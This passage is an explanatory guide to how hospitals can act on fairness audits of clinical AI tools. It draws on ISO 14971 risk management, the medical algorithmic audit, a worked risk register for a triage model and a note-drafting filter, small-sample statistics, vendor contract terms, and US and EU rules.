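An audit produces an estimate with an interval around it. The hospital then has to decide whether to buy the tool, restrict it, switch it off or leave it alone. Medical device makers already follow an international standard, ISO 14971, for such decisions. It is written for manufacturers and does not deal specifically with fairness, but a hospital can borrow its steps.

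### The steps of ISO 14971

The standard distinguishes a hazard, which is a possible source of harm, from the harm itself. With a triage model, the hazard is a wrong "not urgent" rating, and the harm is whatever happens to a very sick patient who waits too long because of it. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. A manufacturer then works through six steps:

1. List the hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse.
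2. Estimate the severity and probability of each harm.
3. Compare each risk with criteria chosen beforehand.
4. Control the unacceptable risks, preferably by changing the design. Added protections such as alarms come next, and warnings to users come last.
5. Judge the remaining risk, including any new risk that the control creates.
6. Keep collecting information once the product is in use.

The standard leaves the criteria in step 3 to the manufacturer, so it cannot settle whether a five-point subgroup gap is acceptable.

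A fairness audit supplies only part of the probability. For the triage model, the full chain is:

serious harms per year = urgent patients × share the model misses × share of misses that staff don't catch × share of delayed patients who are seriously harmed

Suppose an emergency department sees 250 urgent patients a year who need an interpreter. The model misses 24% of them, nurses catch half of the misses, and one delayed patient in ten suffers serious harm. That makes 250 × 0.24 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 3 serious harms a year. If the model misses 10% of 250 urgent English-speaking patients, the same calculation gives 1.25.

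The last two numbers in the chain are usually guesses, and they may also differ between groups. If nurses also struggle to take a history through an interpreter and catch only a fifth of the misses, the number of harms rises from 3 to 4.8. The hospital should therefore work out the risk for each subgroup.

### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, adapted this kind of risk analysis to clinical AI. Their audit has five stages, which they illustrate with a system that detects hip fractures on X-rays:

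- **Scoping** defines what the system is for and which outcomes would be unacceptable.
- **Mapping** follows the patient's path through care and lists what could go wrong at each point.
- **Artifact collection** gathers the test data, the model or access to it, and earlier evaluations.
- **Testing** looks for errors.
- **Reflection** decides what to do about them.

In the mapping stage, auditors rank the risks using failure modes and effects analysis, a method from engineering. They score each failure for severity, how often it occurs, and how likely staff are to detect it in time, then combine the scores into a risk priority number. The hip fracture audit scored severity and occurrence from 1 to 4, where a severity of 4 meant possible injury or death and an occurrence of 4 meant several times a day. It left out detection because staff could not easily have detected most of the failures.

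Liu and colleagues warn against using the number as a measure of safety or setting a pass mark for it. If the auditor multiplies the severity score by the frequency score, a rare failure that can kill (4 × 1) gets the same number as a trivial one that happens all day (1 × 4).

The auditors first read through the hip fracture system's errors and found that many involved abnormal bones, such as those of patients with Paget's disease. They then labeled every abnormal hip and found an error rate of 50% in that group, compared with 2.5% overall. Comparing patients by age and sex might not have revealed this difference.

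The paper also describes a model for detecting collapsed lungs that had an AUC of 0.94 on X-rays showing a chest drain and 0.77 on those without one. A drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did worse on patients who had not yet been treated.

Liu and colleagues use subgroup tests only to identify possible high-risk groups, and want those findings confirmed in a large enough sample. But they accept simulated data for adversarial testing, which deliberately gives a system difficult inputs.

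After an audit, a developer can retrain the model or change its threshold. A hospital usually can't do either, but it can add human checks, stop using the system for some patients, or withdraw it. Liu and colleagues point out that excluding a group may create a two-tier service, with worse care for that group.

### A risk register with two entries

A risk register lists each hazard with its evidence, its control and the person responsible. The invented register below has two entries. Before testing, the hospital set a limit for each and decided that a tool would pass if the whole interval was within the limit and fail if the whole interval was beyond it. If the interval crosses the limit, the result is unresolved.

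| | Triage model | Note-drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The model rates an urgent patient as not urgent | The content filter blocks a harmless psychiatric note |
| Possible harm | Delayed treatment, death | The next clinician has no suicide risk assessment to read |
| Test | Past visits by urgent patients: 400 who spoke English and 200 who needed an interpreter | 400 harmless notes from psychiatry and 400 from other departments, run through the live filter |
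| Result (95% interval) | Sensitivity of 90% and 76%, a gap of 14 points (7 to 21) | Blocked 12% of psychiatric notes (9% to 16%) and 0.5% of others (0.1% to 1.8%) |
| Limit set in advance | A gap of 5 points | 2% of harmless notes in any department |
| Decision | Fail | Fail in psychiatry, pass elsewhere |
| Control | A nurse rechecks "not urgent" ratings with an interpreter present; the vendor investigates | The filter marks psychiatric drafts for review and no longer blocks them |
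| Remaining risk | About one serious harm a year; longer waits | Harmful text may appear in a draft |
| Monitoring | Review of every known miss; running total of the gap | Weekly count of blocks by department; a retest after every filter update |
| Person responsible | Medical director of the emergency department | Chief of psychiatry |

On the hip fracture scales, the triage model might score 4 for severity and 3 for occurrence, and the note-drafting tool 2 and 4. Multiplying severity by occurrence gives 12 and 8, so the hospital would deal with the triage model first.

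The estimate of one serious harm a year assumes that the nurse's recheck raises the share of misses caught from 50% to 80%. The expected number of serious harms is then 250 × 0.24 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.2 a year, close to the 1.25 for English speakers without a recheck. The recheck doesn't improve the model, which will fail the same test next year. The hospital should also measure the share of misses actually caught with the recheck, because the case for keeping the model in use depends on it being 80%.

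For the note-drafting tool, the hospital has to rerun both its harmful and harmless test texts. The tool could also need further entries. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to classify the errors that language models make when they summarize consultations.

A developer could meet a limit on the gap between groups by making the model worse for English speakers. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, instead recommends a minimum performance for every subgroup, below which the hospital does not deploy the system for that subgroup. With a minimum sensitivity of 85%, the triage model would fail for patients who need an interpreter, because the interval for its sensitivity in that group runs from 70% to 82%. Using both the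 gap limit and the minimum seems sensible.

### When the test is too small to decide

Suppose the hospital had found only 40 urgent patients who needed an interpreter, and the model had flagged 32 of them. As in the earlier example with 40 cases, the 10-point gap would have an interval of −3 to 23. The limit of 5 lies inside that interval, so the result is unresolved.

Audits of small groups will usually be unresolved. Even if the model's true sensitivity were 90% in both groups, the hospital would need about 560 urgent patients in each for an 80% chance of passing. If the hospital treats every unresolved result as a failure, it will switch off nearly all its models, but if it treats them as passes, it will miss problems in small groups.

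A hospital can reasonably choose between these options by how severe the potential harm is. The nurse's recheck is a small burden compared with a missed emergency, so the hospital could introduce it before the question is settled. For a tool that drafts appointment reminders, watching for complaints might be enough.

*Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* (2026) recommends reporting the number of events and the interval, then adding data from other hospitals, newly collected cases, statistical methods that borrow information from related groups, and staff's safety concerns. It adds that these can supplement the analysis but do not remove the uncertainty. If a hospital sees 40 patients from a particular group each year, it needs five years to reach 200, while five similar hospitals could reach that number in one year by combining their data.

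Someone should also read the records of the eight patients the model missed. If a clerk without an interpreter entered a one-word complaint for six of them, the hospital has a likely cause that it can fix before any test is large enough to be conclusive. Some large problems are also visible in a few cases. If a model misread five of ten X-rays of abnormal hips, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate on such X-rays would be 19% to 81%, far above an overall error rate of 2.5%.

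Small samples can also trigger needless automatic shutdowns. Liu and colleagues suggest "hard stop" thresholds, minimum performance levels below which the hospital immediately removes the system from use. Suppose the vendor repairs the triage model, and its true sensitivity for patients who need an interpreter stays at 90%. With 62 urgent cases a quarter, chance alone would push the measured sensitivity below a hard stop of 85% in about 9% of quarters, which makes a 30% chance of at least one needless shutdown each year. A hard stop therefore needs either more cases or a rule based on several quarters, such as the running total described earlier. The hospital also needs a working substitute for when it shuts the system down.

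### Frameworks for language models

Templin and colleagues published a five-step audit for language models in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Orion Health's *trustworthy ai in healthcare open vs closed llms* lists the steps: agree on the aims and measures with the people affected, calibrate the model to the hospital's patients, test it by changing details in cases, decide whether the results are acceptable, and keep evaluating the model while it is in use.

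In the second step, the hospital uses the model to generate a simulated patient population and compares it with the real one. If they differ, the hospital can train the model further or have clinicians correct it. This is cheap and protects privacy, but a match between the two populations is not evidence of fair care, for the reasons given earlier.

The fourth step includes comparing the model's performance with that of clinicians doing the same task without it, which many audits leave out. If nurses working alone missed 30% of urgent patients who needed an interpreter, switching off a model that misses 24% could lead to more of these patients being missed.

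The framework's fifth step suggests checking at least 200 recent records each quarter and investigating if accuracy changes by more than, for instance, 5%. At 90% accuracy, 200 records give a margin of error of about 4 points, which is just small enough to detect a 5-point change across the whole hospital. A group that makes up a tenth of patients would have 20 records and a margin of 13 points, so this check would miss most changes that affect only one group.

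Not every tool needs that much work, and two frameworks from 2026 sort uses of language models by risk. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* has three tiers, based on the consequences of an error, whether staff can reverse the decision, and how much human judgment the task needs. The tier does not depend on how sophisticated the model is, so the same output may be acceptable in one setting and not in another.

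The other framework, published in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics*, has four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Scheduling, billing questions, general patient education | Local procedures, human approval of public material |
| Moderate | Summaries of records, drafts of notes, symptom checkers | Clinician review, training, audit logs |
| High | Telehealth triage support, treatment recommendations, discharge summaries | Clinical validation, continuous monitoring, control of model updates |
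| Critical | Autonomous diagnosis or prescribing, mental health chatbots without clinician oversight | No routine use without regulatory approval, safety trials and human override |

Tiers like these are a useful start, but a tool's label can understate its risk. Scheduling is in the lowest tier, yet the San Francisco scheduling tool described earlier gave some patients double-booked appointments partly because of their ethnicity. *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* makes the same point about administrative tools and recommends classifying a tool by its actual place in the patient's care.

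### Owners and vendors

*AI Safety in Health Systems*, a March 2026 report from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026). Hospitals normally learn about safety problems from staff, patients and families. But patients rarely know that an AI tool was used in their care, and an incident report may not mention the tool.

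The report recommends an inventory of every clinical AI tool, with the name of the person accountable for each. Each tool should have two owners, one who knows the clinical work and one who knows the technology, even when a vendor supplies it. A separate team should oversee the owners and, if possible, share no members with them. Before a tool goes live, the owners should write down its risks, the limits that trigger action, and a plan for pausing it without disrupting care.

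Duke's hospitals have added an AI flag to their ordinary incident reports. A clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team investigate each flagged report with the tool's owners. Fairness complaints that aren't safety events go into a separate register. This arrangement seems practical because front-line staff have no new system to learn. But the report describing it draws on a workshop and conversations with experts, and gives no figures on whether any of these measures prevented harm. One of its authors also belongs to the Duke program it presents as an example.

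Hospitals depend on vendors for much of the evidence. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (November 2026) urged hospital leaders to set up governance before deploying a tool, demand transparency from vendors, build equity into clinical work, and make disparities visible. The article assigns decisions to specific leaders and provides a checklist to use before buying, sample contract clauses, and criteria for keeping race or ancestry as a model variable. Runquist acknowledges that most of the evidence concerns bias against Black patients, so a hospital that follows the article should still choose its own subgroups.

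*When Innovation Leaves People Behind* (2026) is more specific about what vendors should disclose. Combined with the advice from Liu and colleagues and from Joyce and colleagues, it suggests that a contract should require:

- sensitivity, false alarm rate and calibration for each subgroup, with intervals;
- the makeup of the patient groups used to develop and test the tool, and how much of their data was missing;
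- a way for the hospital to run its own cases through the tool;
- notice of any update that could affect safety.

The vendor should also give the number of patients with the condition in each subgroup, so that the hospital can tell whether the test was large enough.

Small hospitals have the least capacity to check AI tools for fairness. An interviewee told Digital Health Insights that these hospitals often have to use tools as supplied. Many of their patients also belong to groups that are underrepresented in research. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small systems and for safety-net systems, which treat many poor or uninsured patients. Joyce and colleagues recommend sharing the work, and cite the American College of Radiology's registry, which pools results for certain AI tools from participating organizations and reports back to each one. In June 2026, Olsen reported in *HHS details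 takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that the health sector had also asked the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for help evaluating tools.

A small hospital can at least look for gross failures. Suppose a vendor reports 88% sensitivity for a group, and the hospital has 15 cases from that group. If the vendor's figure holds locally, the tool would miss five or more of them only about 3% of the time, so a result that high should prompt a call to the vendor. Four or fewer misses would be only weak evidence that the tool performs as reported, because the hospital would see that result almost four times in five even if the true local sensitivity were 78%.

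### What the rules require

Some of these measures are legal duties, but few rules say what counts as an adequate test.

| Rule or guidance | Whom it addresses | Place for simulated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 (US) | Hospitals that receive federal money | Sets no test method, so simulated tests can support a hospital's case |
| HTI-1 (US) | Developers of certified records software | Asks developers to describe their tests and does not demand a particular kind of data |
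| Food and Drug Administration guidance (US) | Device makers | Has a route for physics-based simulations |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI (US) | Hospitals, voluntarily | Sets no test method |
| AI Act (EU) | Device makers and the hospitals that use their products | Names synthetic data as an option to consider before using sensitive personal data |

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health care. The 2024 rule under it (Federal Register, 2024) requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find "patient care decision support tools", including AI, that use any of those characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A search for such tools would not have found the cost-based score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because race was not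 an input, but the general ban still applies to scores like it.

A court struck down parts of the rule in October 2025, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The rest remains in force, according to a June notice in the Federal Register (2026), which does not list the section on decision tools among the affected provisions.

A 2026 rule under Title VI, the older law against racial discrimination in federally funded programs, may matter more to auditors. Under the rule, described in KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), HHS will no longer use disparate impact, meaning unequal effects from a neutral practice, to establish discrimination under that law. Subgroup gaps are evidence of such effects. Section 1557's racial protections come from Title VI, so the change could weaken enforcement against tools that disadvantage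 a group unintentionally. Hospitals need legal advice on this, but the clinical reasons for finding such gaps have not changed.

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes how many institutions have stopped using race in clinical formulas. This leaves fewer tools to search for but doesn't make the remaining ones fair. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026) notes that proxies for race may remain, and that auditors may need to know patients' race to detect unequal performance.

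Since January 2025, HTI-1, a federal rule on health software, has required developers of certified records systems to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including how they tested those tools for fairness. In December 2025, HHS proposed removing this requirement. A hospital should check the status of that proposal, but a contract that requires the same information protects the hospital whether or not the rule changes.

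The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. Its January 2025 draft guidance recommends that makers report performance by subgroup, and Liu and colleagues quote older guidance that labeling should include differences by sex, race or ethnicity. FDA guidance is not binding. Joyce and colleagues point out that many documentation and administrative tools fall outside the agency's authority, and in January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on which decision support software it regulates. A hospital should therefore ask whether the FDA has reviewed a tool.

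The FDA's 2023 guidance on computational modeling explains how a device maker can show that a simulation is credible. It covers models built from physics or known mechanisms and excludes purely data-driven ones, so it would better support tests that use a physics-based breast simulation than tests that use X-rays generated by a model trained on existing images.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued voluntary guidance on responsible AI use with the Coalition for Health AI. The guidance includes risk and bias assessment, continued monitoring and confidential reporting of safety events. Joyce and colleagues say these events include near misses and declining performance.

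The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2, 2026 as the start date for its high-risk requirements on emergency triage systems, and August 2, 2027 for those on AI in medical devices that need outside review. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so hospitals should confirm the current dates before planning. The Act requires representative test data. It also lets developers use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. A developer could cite the weaknesses of generated test sets described earlier to justify using real records for a rare group.

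### The objection that audits become paperwork

A hospital can have an inventory, a register and a committee without changing how it uses a tool. The review of emergency medicine found only one study that reported subgroup performance as the review recommends, and none that had set a minimum in advance. Without a minimum, a hospital can record any result as acceptable. Paperwork can also grow easily. Joyce and colleagues describe one health system where five groups each have a 12-question assessment, so a tool that needs full review requires answers to 60 questions. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (2026) notes that it is still unclear whether standards for AI should be binding or only aspirational.

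Hospitals are usually advised to give someone the power to act on audit results. Alluhaibi wants them to assign responsibility for approving thresholds, responding to remaining disparities and documenting repairs. That helps, but the person responsible can still sign the forms without fixing the problem. Setting limits before the test is a stronger safeguard because it makes a bad result harder to explain away. But these limits can also do harm if nobody compares the tool with the care patients would get without it, since a blocked tool may have been better.

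A hospital can test its own process the way researchers test an audit, by submitting a model with a planted disparity for approval without telling the reviewers and seeing whether they stop it. It could also count the tools it has restricted, repaired or withdrawn because of an audit. If there are none after several years, either the tools are unusually good or the audits have no effect.

The objection is harder to answer on cost. At the Stanford audit's average of 115 working hours per setting, a hospital with 50 tools would need 5,750 hours, or about three full-time staff for a year. Few hospitals will pay for that, and requiring it would probably lead to 50 superficial audits. It would be better to test the five riskiest tools properly and list the other 45 as untested.
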